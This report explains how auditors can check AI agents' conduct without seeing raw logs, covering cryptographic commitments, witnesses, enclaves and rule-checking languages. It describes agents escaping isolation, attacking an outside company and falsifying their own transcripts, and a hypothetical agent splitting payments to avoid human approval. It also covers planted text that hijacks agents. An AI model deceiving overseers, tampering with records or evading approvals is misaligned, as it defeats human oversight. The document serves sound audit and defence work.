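# Auditing AI agents without disclosing their raw logs

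## What auditors need from agent records and why the records are withheld

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It searches files, calls other software, sends messages, and reads the results before choosing its next step. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake may do harm, such as moving money, before a person acts on it. Organisations that run agents therefore keep detailed logs of their work, and some laws require them to. Auditing an agent means checking claims about its conduct against those logs, but the logs contain a great deal of other people's confidential information. Cryptographers, statisticians and hardware makers have developed several ways to check a claim about data without showing the data to the checker. How well these methods can work for agents depends on what an auditor needs from the logs and what the auditor would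 gain by reading them directly.

### One session of a payment agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle payments for business clients, and the agent completes 1,000,000 sessions a quarter. In one session, a client's bookkeeper asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 14,200 euros. The agent opens the client's file, looks up the balance and the supplier's account number, and writes a few lines of reasoning about whether the invoice looks genuine. It asks a bank employee for approval, receives it, sends the payment and replies that the transfer cost 12 euros. The agent record, or trace, is the ordered log of the session: the prompts (the instructions and messages given to the model), the written reasoning, every tool call (a request to another program, such as the payment system) and its result, the approval and the final reply.

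The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and holds its records. It wants to prove that it follows its rules, but the same records reveal its fraud checks and prompts, which a thief or competitor could use, and may contain failures it would rather not disclose. The auditor is the outside party that must reach a finding, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator or an assessor hired by a large client. It wants evidence the bank could not have manipulated in its own favour. Much of the data in the records belongs to the client, the bookkeeper, the supplier and the employee who gave the approval, none of whom take part in the audit. They want someone to find out if the bank has overcharged them, but they do not want strangers going through their accounts.

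The bank has promised its regulator three things:

- Rule A: a human approves every payment above 10,000 euros before the agent makes it.
- Rule B: the agent never opens one client's file while serving another.
- Rule C: the agent never misstates a fee.

To check Rule A, an auditor needs an amount and two times. Rule B requires a record that identifies both the client in the session and the owner of each file. Rule C is harder to check because the agent describes fees in ordinary language, and "roughly a tenth of a per cent" may be right, wrong or misleading depending on the tariff. All three checks also require completeness, meaning that the log contains every event it should. A log that omits file openings, for example, can't show a breach of Rule B. The checks also require source integrity, meaning that each entry was true when it was written.

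### A verdict, a number or an exploration

An auditor may want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a human approved every payment above 10,000 euros last quarter. One unapproved payment in a million sessions makes the answer no. Or the auditor may want a number, such as the share of sessions in which the agent misstated a fee. An estimate is often enough for that, so the auditor may need only a sample of sessions.

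Exploration starts without a fixed question. An auditor reading through sessions might notice that the agent has started paying 14,200-euro invoices in two instalments of 7,100 euros, so that no human sees them. This complies with Rule A but defeats its purpose. People usually write a rule against splitting invoices only after someone has seen it happen.

Evaluators of advanced AI disagree about which of these an audit should aim for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, so the audit ends in verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human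 control. The objection has less force for a bank, where the duty to approve large payments is exact. It still applies to anything the bank's rules do not cover, and a technique limited to questions fixed in advance will not find the split invoices.

### Confidential access to raw records

The simplest arrangement is to let the auditor read the records, or a lightly redacted version, under a promise of confidentiality. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and published the terms in unusual detail.

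For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works). They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how each company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote a public report that the companies could not veto. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

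METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. It also acknowledges that its evaluators flagged a redaction only where they thought it highly relevant to their conclusions, and that they set a fairly high bar for contesting one, partly because their work depends on good relations with the companies.

Auditors also have to keep what they learn confidential. METR sorts this information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

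Outside evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access much like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, including METR, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

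GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes continuous assessment of the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI.

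Giving auditors deeper access has not given the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up rival developers. The public did not receive the records behind the finding, so it had to rely on METR's reputation.

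### What a reader of raw records can find

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

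A log of actions alone would have established that the attack took place. METR could also infer the motive from the agents' written reasoning. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than in stealing the answers. This difference affects the remedy, because a company that suspected theft would lock up the answers and leave the actual incentive in place. However, a model's written reasoning is only evidence about what drives its behaviour, and it can mislead.

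Anyone working from a list of rules drawn up in June would probably have missed that finding. METR thinks an incident investigation should answer similarly open-ended questions. According to The Decoder, these include how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

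Details about agents' behaviour can change an auditor's judgement even when they are second-hand. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its own models. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They saw only the cases that Anthropic had chosen to write up, not the underlying logs.

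An audit of this kind depends on who chooses the material. At OpenAI, the investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more broadly selected transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. To estimate how much was still missing, the team drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that sent it. It estimated that it held a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the main message board. It also found that agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases it found were small and obvious, and it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Even reading every line of a raw log therefore doesn't guarantee that the record is complete or unfalsified.

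### What raw access costs

OpenAI's transcripts came from a test, but a bank's come from its clients, so an audit can expose the details of people outside the bank. METR's agreements give companies a say over what information leaves the company. The bookkeeper and the supplier in the payment session, who gave the bank their details to get an invoice paid, have no comparable right.

Light redaction helps them only partly. Even with the names removed, a payment of an unusual amount to a small clinic on a known day still identifies the payer to anyone who knows a little about that person. Heavier redaction removes evidence the auditor needs. If the bank strips out every client identifier, the auditor can no longer check Rule B, which depends on whose file the agent opened. The bank could replace each client's name with a code that stays the same throughout the records. The auditor could then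 check Rule B, but the code would also link all of a client's sessions, so one recognisable payment would identify the client in every session.

Each copy of the records can also be stolen. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either incident. An auditor holding the records of twenty banks would be a more attractive target than any one of the banks.

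The volume of records is also a problem. If a trained reader needs five minutes per session, the bank's million sessions take about 83,000 hours, or more than 180 people working full time for the whole quarter. Sampling reduces both the labour and the exposure, and it suits an auditor who wants a number. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no misstated fee can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent, though that could still mean up to 1,000 bad sessions. The sample is close to useless for a verdict. If the agent broke Rule A in ten of the million sessions, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 3 per cent.

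AI systems can read the transcripts, and they did most of the reading at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), and METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits to analyse them. METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help, but that the AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, so METR could not rule out that they had lied. Using an AI reader solves little for the bank's clients, because their records would still be given to someone else.

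### Hashes, signatures and leakage

The alternatives to reading the logs rely on two standard tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit of one payment gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the bank gives the auditor the hash of today's log and later substitutes an altered log, the auditor can detect the change because the hashes won't match. The hash does not show that the original log was true or complete.

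To create a digital signature, a program combines the signer's private key, which stays secret, with the hash of the file. Anyone with the matching public key, which can be shared freely, can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If the bank's employees sign their approvals with keys that the agent cannot reach, the agent cannot forge the approval that Rule A requires. However, an employee can still produce valid signatures without reading the requests.

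Leakage is whatever the auditor or the public learns beyond the agreed answer. It can come from the size of a file, the time of an entry or the number of sessions a client had in a week. Silence can also leak information. METR warns its staff against confirming even that they lack access to something, because a listener can work out the rest by exclusion. A hash leaks the data behind it when they are easy to guess. If the bank publishes the hash of a single payment amount that is a whole number of euros below 100,000, anyone with a laptop can hash every possible amount in about a second and find the match.

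## Committing to a log so that it cannot be changed later

An operator can fix the contents of a log by publishing a commitment, a short value that binds the operator to those contents without revealing them. If the bank publishes a single hash of the whole quarter's log, an auditor can check it only by receiving and hashing all 1,000,000 sessions, and the bank can rewrite the log until the quarter ends. A hash chain lets the bank commit to the log as it grows, and a Merkle tree lets it reveal one session and prove that the session belongs to the committed log without showing the others.

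### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ entry(i) )

The sign ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a string of zeros in place of the previous hash. If the bank alters entry 5,000, that entry's hash and every later hash change. The latest hash, called the head, fixes the content and order of every entry so far, and the bank can publish it each evening. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

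A chain is inefficient for checking a single session. The auditor has to recompute every link from that session to the head, so the bank must hand over all the later entries. With a more careful design, the bank hands over only one hash per later entry, but that is still about 32 megabytes for the first session of the quarter.

### Merkle trees, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs. The program hashes each session, then hashes the results two at a time, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, illustrate it with a tree of seven entries:

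```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \    |
     a   b c   d e  f   7
```

Here a to f are the hashes of sessions 1 to 6, and j is the hash of session 7, which has no partner. The program puts one marker byte in front of a session and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.

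An inclusion proof shows that a session is in the log. For session 4, the bank gives the auditor the session and the hashes c, g and l. The auditor hashes the session to get d, hashes c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the result equals the published root, session 4 is in the log at that position. The auditor sees only hashes of the other six sessions.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. The bank's 1,000,000 sessions fit within the 1,048,576 places that 20 doublings give, so a proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

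A consistency proof shows that the bank has only added to the log. Suppose the log held four sessions on Monday, with root k, and seven on Tuesday. The bank hands over l, the hash covering the three new sessions, and the auditor hashes k with l. If this gives Tuesday's root, Monday's four sessions are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes can need more hashes, but by Laurie and colleagues' upper limit, a log of a million entries needs at most 21, or 672 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, which has long used this method, now protects billions of certificates.

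### Guessable entries and salts

The inclusion proof for session 4 contains c, the hash of session 3. A complete session usually contains too much unpredictable text for anyone to guess. But the bank may prefer to commit to smaller entries, so that it can open an approval without opening the conversation around it. A laptop can recover a small entry from its hash, as it can a bare payment amount. If an approval consists of an employee's number, a time to the second and a yes or no, a bank with 40 employees has only about 6.9 million possible entries a day, which the laptop could try in little more than a minute.

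A salt prevents this. Before hashing an entry, the program joins it to 32 random bytes and stores those bytes with the entry. A guesser would have to guess the salt as well, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. When the bank opens the entry to an auditor, it also hands over the salt so the auditor can recompute the hash. Each entry needs its own salt, because if the whole log shared one, opening a single entry would let the auditor guess all the others.

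### Showing different logs to different auditors

Nothing described so far stops the bank from keeping two logs. It could give its regulator the root of a log that omits the unapproved payments, and give a large client's assessor the root of another. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency test, and neither auditor would notice unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism exists.

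The usual mechanism is a witness, an outside organisation that keeps the last root it received from the bank. It asks for a consistency proof before signing the next root, and never signs two different roots for logs of the same length. Auditors accept only roots that carry enough witness signatures. If the rule is three signatures out of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to break these rules and sign both. The witnesses see only a root and the number of entries, so they learn how busy the agent is but nothing about the clients.

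A timestamping service can sign the root together with the current time, which proves that the log existed by then. This prevents the bank from writing a convenient log after a client complains and backdating it. But the service would also sign two conflicting roots, so the bank could still keep two logs unless it must publish every root in one place that all auditors consult. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a public blockchain for this purpose. It points out that the integrity checks Amazon's cloud service provides for its own logs rely on trusting Amazon, so they fail in a dispute with Amazon.

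The interval between signatures also matters. If the witnesses sign once a day, the bank has until the evening to rewrite that day's entries.

### When the bank must delete an entry

Data protection law can require the bank to erase personal data even after it has committed to the log. The bank can comply without changing the commitment if it deletes the entry and its salt but keeps the entry's hash. The root stays the same, and the inclusion proofs for all other entries still work.

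The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, still counts a salted hash of personal data as personal data in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Once the operator deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided the hash function remains unbroken and no copy of the salt has leaked. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient on a public blockchain. It also advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because erasure requests are then hard to honour. It is safer for a bank to publish only roots and keep the hashes of individual entries in its own systems, where auditors receive the few they need.

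Once an entry is deleted, nobody can check it against Rule A, which requires a human to approve every payment above 10,000 euros. The bank could also remove an awkward session and call the removal lawful. It should therefore record each deletion in a new entry that gives the position, date and legal ground, so that an auditor can count the gaps and ask about them. The EDPB notes that EU money-laundering rules require firms to keep transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. If the bank commits to each field separately, it could delete a bookkeeper's chatty message and still keep the amount and the approval.

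### Omitted payments and invented approvals

A log can lack completeness or source integrity even if the bank commits to it honestly and every proof verifies. It lacks completeness if the agent pays 14,200 euros without asking anyone and the bank's logging software writes no entry. The root that the bank computes that evening, and that the witnesses sign, covers only what the software did write. The log lacks source integrity if the software records that employee 17 approved the payment at 10:02, when employee 17 never saw the request.

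Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger seals on the operator's own records cannot reveal an action that was left out of them. In one possible history, the agent made payments a and b, both approved. In another, it also made payment c without approval and left it out of the log. The auditor receives the same entries, signatures and signed roots either way, so any test that passes the bank in the first history also passes it in the second, where it has broken Rule A. An auditor who sees only the operator's records can therefore never soundly conclude that the operator kept the rule. Showing a breach is easier, because it takes only one payment that an outside party recorded and a complete list of approvals that contains none for it.

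*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in working software. It studies harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and also write the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. In the sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. Gaps can also occur without bad intent. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs when run exactly as released, because it rejected certain model replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

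Dai and colleagues tested a second writer as a remedy. This separate process logged all traffic between harness and model, every program the harness started and every file it changed, and the researchers compared its log with the harness's own. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The test covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the result assumes that whoever runs the second writer is honest, since a bank that runs both the harness and the second writer can falsify both logs. As a partial safeguard, the researchers checked the second log against the model provider's stored copies, which matched it byte for byte on all 708 calls. To use this check, however, a bank would have to leave its clients' data with the provider.

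### Making the log the only route to a payment

Another approach makes it impossible to pay without logging. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, put one component, which they call the Effector, between the agent and anything it can change. Their argument that the log is then complete rests on four assumptions:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change within a declared boundary.
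2. Before each change, the Effector sends an entry to a separate recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Every change therefore has an entry that predates it. At the bank, the Effector would hold the only key that the payment network accepts, so the agent could not send 14,200 euros without leaving an entry.

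Rhodes and Kang bound the chance that an attacker gets an invalid run accepted by a negligible cryptographic term plus three others, ε(tc) + ε(dep) + ε(clock). These three cover ways the assumptions can fail: changes that escape the log, inputs that nobody declared, and faults in the recorder's clock. Longer keys do not reduce them. If an engineer keeps a spare copy of the payment key for emergencies, ε(tc) rises by an amount that the auditor cannot calculate from the bound.

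The design also assumes that the component authorising each action is honest. It is built to contain a compromised agent, but the bank's regulator must also consider a dishonest bank, which would run the Effector, the recorder and the authorising component itself. To guard against this, an outside party would have to hold some of the keys. The four assumptions also concern only lasting changes, and opening another client's file, which Rule B forbids, changes nothing. To cover Rule B, the bank would have to put the credentials for reading files behind the same gate.

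The overhead looks modest. In a prototype on a single machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, and a typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes. The prototype rejected every attack in its tests, but those attacks broke exactly the links it was built to check. The result therefore confirms that the code works but provides little evidence about the credentials in a real bank.

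Preventing invented approvals requires a further safeguard. Zhao argues that an approval should come from a system the agent does not control and should name the exact action. If employee 17's signature covers the amount and the supplier's account number, and the Effector checks the signature before paying, the agent cannot reuse an old approval for a different payment.

### Receipts and enclaves

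Other organisations see some of what an agent does and can keep evidence of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a witnessed log. Each receipt takes about half a millisecond to create and occupies 467 bytes. In the bank's case, the natural issuer is the supplier's bank, because it must receive the 14,200 euros for the payment to succeed. The paying bank cannot forge or withdraw that receipt, so an auditor with access to the receipts could find payments missing from the paying bank's log. The two banks could also use secure multiparty computation to match their records without showing them to each other.

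Receipts cannot help verify the approval, because the supplier's bank never sees it, or compliance with Rule B, because no outsider sees an internal file being opened. A receiving bank could also collude. A valid receipt proves that it is in the log, but not that the log's operator has returned all the others, so an operator could return ten genuine receipts and withhold ten more. Strangers can also count an agent's dealings with a particular service, because the unencrypted part of each receipt shows which service signed it and carries a code for the agent's authorisation. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

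The bank could also run the logging software in an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program loaded in the enclave. An auditor who has inspected that program then knows that no administrator at the bank has replaced it with one that skips entries.

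The attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the data it receives is true. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that ties an attestation to a committed value and to a zero-knowledge proof about that value, and lists this gap as a remaining limitation. To narrow the gap, the enclave should receive data over an encrypted connection directly from the source system, so that the surrounding computer can delay messages but not change them. Gopalakrishna specified this connection but did not measure it, and tested the rest of the system with a simulated attestation service rather than real hardware. The source at the bank is the bank's own approval system, so even with this connection, the enclave will record any false approval that system contains.

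Enclaves protect better against omitted log entries when they also hold the payment key. If the payment network accepts only a key that exists inside the enclave, and the program there logs each payment before making it, the bank's staff cannot make an unlogged payment through that channel. They can still make one through any other channel the bank keeps open.

### Open-source logging tools

Several free tools now produce tamper-evident agent logs. *halo-record*, a Python package, writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as an entry in a hash chain, which anyone can verify without a key. It hashes the arguments of each call and adds a redacted summary, so the raw values stay out of the log. The redaction looks for common patterns of secrets and personal data (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*), so it could miss unusual ones. The project page describes hashing the arguments but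 doesn't mention salting them. Without a salt, someone could guess a payment amount and check it against the hash.

An optional witness stores the number of entries and the head of the chain. The project page acknowledges that a chain held by the operator cannot prove completeness, and that a witness run by the operator will not convince a customer. But it goes too far in presenting an outside witness as the solution. An outside witness can expose the removal of entries it has already counted, but according to Zhao's argument it cannot reveal a payment that the recorder never logged.

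The number of competing log formats is growing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log with a mandatory hash chain and optional signatures. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) proposes another standard and acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new. Use is at an early stage. Brian Kuan, the developer of *halo-record*, told Zorz that its adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

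## Turning legal and policy duties into rules a program can check

An auditor who reads a session can refine the question along the way. If an employee approved 14,200 euros and the agent then paid 18,900, the auditor can ask the employee what the approval was meant to cover and decide whether the bank broke its rule. When the log stays hidden, a program checks it and the auditor sees only the answer. Whoever writes the program must therefore decide how to treat every borderline case before knowing which ones will occur. They have to write the rule as a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false for a given record.

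*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes between trusting that a program ran correctly and trusting that it reflects what people intended. Cryptography and secure hardware can support the first, but the second depends on how well someone translated the duty into code.

### Rule A as a formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for order in time. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. A formula is true or false at each position in a numbered list of events. Four operators are enough here:

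- **φ → ψ** ("if φ then ψ") is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.
- **once φ** is true at a position if φ is true there or at any earlier position.
- **eventually φ** is true at a position if φ is true there or at any later position.
- **always φ** is true of a trace if φ is true at every position.

With p for a payment's reference number and a for its amount in euros, Rule A, on human approval of large payments, becomes:

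always, for all p and a: ( pay(p, a) and a > 10,000 ) → once approve(p)

The table evaluates the part after "always" on two six-event traces, which differ only in the order of events 4 and 5.

| Position | First trace | Result | Second trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open client's file | true | open client's file | true |
| 2 | look up balance | true | look up balance | true |
| 3 | ask approval for 501 | true | ask approval for 501 | true |
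| 4 | approve(501) | true | pay(501, 14,200) | **false** |
| 5 | pay(501, 14,200) | true | approve(501) | true |
| 6 | reply to client | true | reply to client | true |

At most positions there is no large payment, so the left side of the arrow is false and the implication is true. At position 5 of the first trace, the program finds a payment above 10,000 euros, looks back and finds the approval at position 4. In the second trace, it finds the payment at position 4 but no approval at positions 1 to 4. The implication is false at that position, which makes "always" false, and the approval one step later doesn't change that. A program that only counted large payments and approvals would have passed both traces.

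Rule B does not depend on earlier events: for every file the agent opens, the owner must be the client of the current session.

A duty to do something later is harder to check while the agent is still working. If the bank had to send a receipt eventually, a missing receipt would not show a violation until the session ended. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same formulas to block an agent's calls and to score finished traces, but it checks rules of this kind only on finished traces.

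### Choices the formula forces

The formula above treats the payment of 18,900 euros as approved. Its term approve(p) identifies the payment but not the amount, so an approval of 14,200 euros still counts after the supplier sends a corrected invoice. Writing approve(p, a) instead, where a is the amount, would make the same session a breach. The bank's original promise, in plain English, could be read either way.

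The word "human" also needs a definition. The log may show that employee 17's account approved the payment, but the account could belong to someone on leave, or a script could be using it. The predicate might require a signature from a key the agent cannot access, and might also require that the employee held an approver's role at the time. Checking the role would require a second record of who held which role and when.

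A predicate may also need to check more than one session. Suppose the employee approves a payment on Monday and the agent makes it in a new session on Tuesday. A predicate that checks each session separately reports a breach. One that searches the whole log finds the approval, but then someone must decide whether approvals expire. To catch an invoice split into two payments of 7,100 euros, the predicate would have to add up payments to the same supplier over some period. It would then flag legitimate instalments too, unless its authors found a way to distinguish them from split invoices.

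### Predicates that never apply

An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the predicate recognises a payment by the tool name "send_payment", and halfway through the quarter the bank's engineers rename the tool "create_transfer". No event after that matches pay(p, a), so every later session passes, including those with unapproved payments, and a cryptographic proof of the result would still be valid.

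*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates parts of two American laws into logic, HIPAA for health records and GLBA for financial ones. One GLBA clause restricts what an outside firm may do with personal information it has received from a financial institution. If a bank gives data to firm X, the clause applies when X passes the data to firm Y. It doesn't apply when Y passes the data to firm Z, because Y received the data from X rather than from the bank. The formula is therefore true for that second transfer. DeYoung and colleagues regard this as a loophole in the wording and propose a version that traces the data back to its origin.

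As a simple precaution, the program can also report how many payments triggered Rule A. If the count is zero, or far below the number of large transfers the payment network recorded, the auditor knows something is wrong. The count does reveal a little about the bank's business. The auditor can also plant breaches in a test copy of the bank's system and see whether the predicate catches them. Invented log entries are a weaker test because they contain the tool names the auditor expects.

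### How much of a privacy law a program can check

DeYoung and colleagues translated all 84 of HIPAA's clauses on disclosing health information into formulas. A disclosure is lawful if at least one clause permits it and none forbids it. But many clauses depend on things a program can't determine from a log, such as whether a hospital suspects that a death resulted from a crime.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for such cases, called reduce. It treats each basic condition as true, false or unknown, evaluates as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns a shorter formula containing the rest. In the paper's example, Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and someone in the records department sends her a message on day 11. The law allows 30 days but also requires a reply as soon as feasible. The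 program confirms that the sender had the right role and that the message met the 30-day deadline. People must still decide whether the message contained Alice's record and whether a reply was feasible on day 3 or day 7. When more of the log arrives, the program can run again on the shorter formula.

Of the 881 basic conditions in the HIPAA formulas, 578 need human judgement. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest design work, such as standardising message formats, would let a program decide 402 of these. A program could already check the other 303, so the total would rise to about 80 per cent of all conditions. It could then decide every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses, at least four-fifths of the conditions in another 24, and none in six. These figures count conditions in the text of the law, so they are a poor guide to how much a program could check on an average day in a hospital,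 where a few clauses may account for most disclosures. Garg and colleagues had no real logs to measure that.

The algorithm can report a breach only if the log is complete up to the time in question. Otherwise the consent, or in the bank's case the approval, might be in a file that nobody has supplied, so the algorithm should return "unknown". If it reported a breach anyway, an unlogged approval could make an innocent bank look guilty, which is the converse of Zhao's point about omitted payments.

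*Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues, 2015) later adapted the algorithm to run on encrypted logs. The encryption hides most of the data but reveals enough for a program to search and match entries, so whoever runs the audit still learns something about the patterns in them.

### Policy languages for agents

Since 2025, several groups have built languages for writing such rules for AI agents, mostly to stop forbidden actions before they happen. Auditors can often use the same rules afterwards.

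In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. One example runs before any money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code runs and every hazardous action in a set of simulated household tasks. The share of safe household tasks that the agent completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Each check took a few milliseconds.

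Rules written by a language model did less well. Those from OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken, caught 87 per cent of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household tasks, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 per cent (the share of flagged actions that were really dangerous) and a recall of 70.96 per cent (the share of dangerous actions that the rules flagged). They also say the rules caught 95.56 per cent of risky cases, which is inconsistent with that recall. Some rules were too narrow or too broad. One protected only the sensitive files that had appeared in the model's examples, and another banned pouring liquids altogether, so the agent could not water a houseplant.

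*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of permitted and forbidden tool calls, with conditions on their arguments. This format suits Rule B, since the list can permit opening only the current client's files. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks containing planted text meant to hijack an agent, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent with rules written by a language model, and to zero with rules refined by hand. That is a point in favour of human authors, though *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing Progent's policies by hand remains error-prone.

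Temporal logic helps with Rule A because the rule depends on earlier events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that releases a tool call only if a solver confirms that the trace will still obey the temporal rules, and proves that a compliant trace stays compliant. The proof covers the rules as written, even if some of them never apply.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Rule A. It applied five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" to recorded agent sessions. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless sessions. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless sessions. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so every transfer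 looked unapproved, and the temporal formula did no more than a search for the word "transfer" would.

Errors arose when the researchers translated tool names into events, not in the checking software. On another set of 483 recorded attacks, three existing checkers and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347. But the researchers' pattern for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. Attackers could also interfere with the records. One rule checked where a payee's details had come from, and a single planted line of text defeated it in 94 to 99 per cent of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them closed this gap. A bank's predicate should likewise accept an approval only from the approval system, never from text that merely contains the word "approved".

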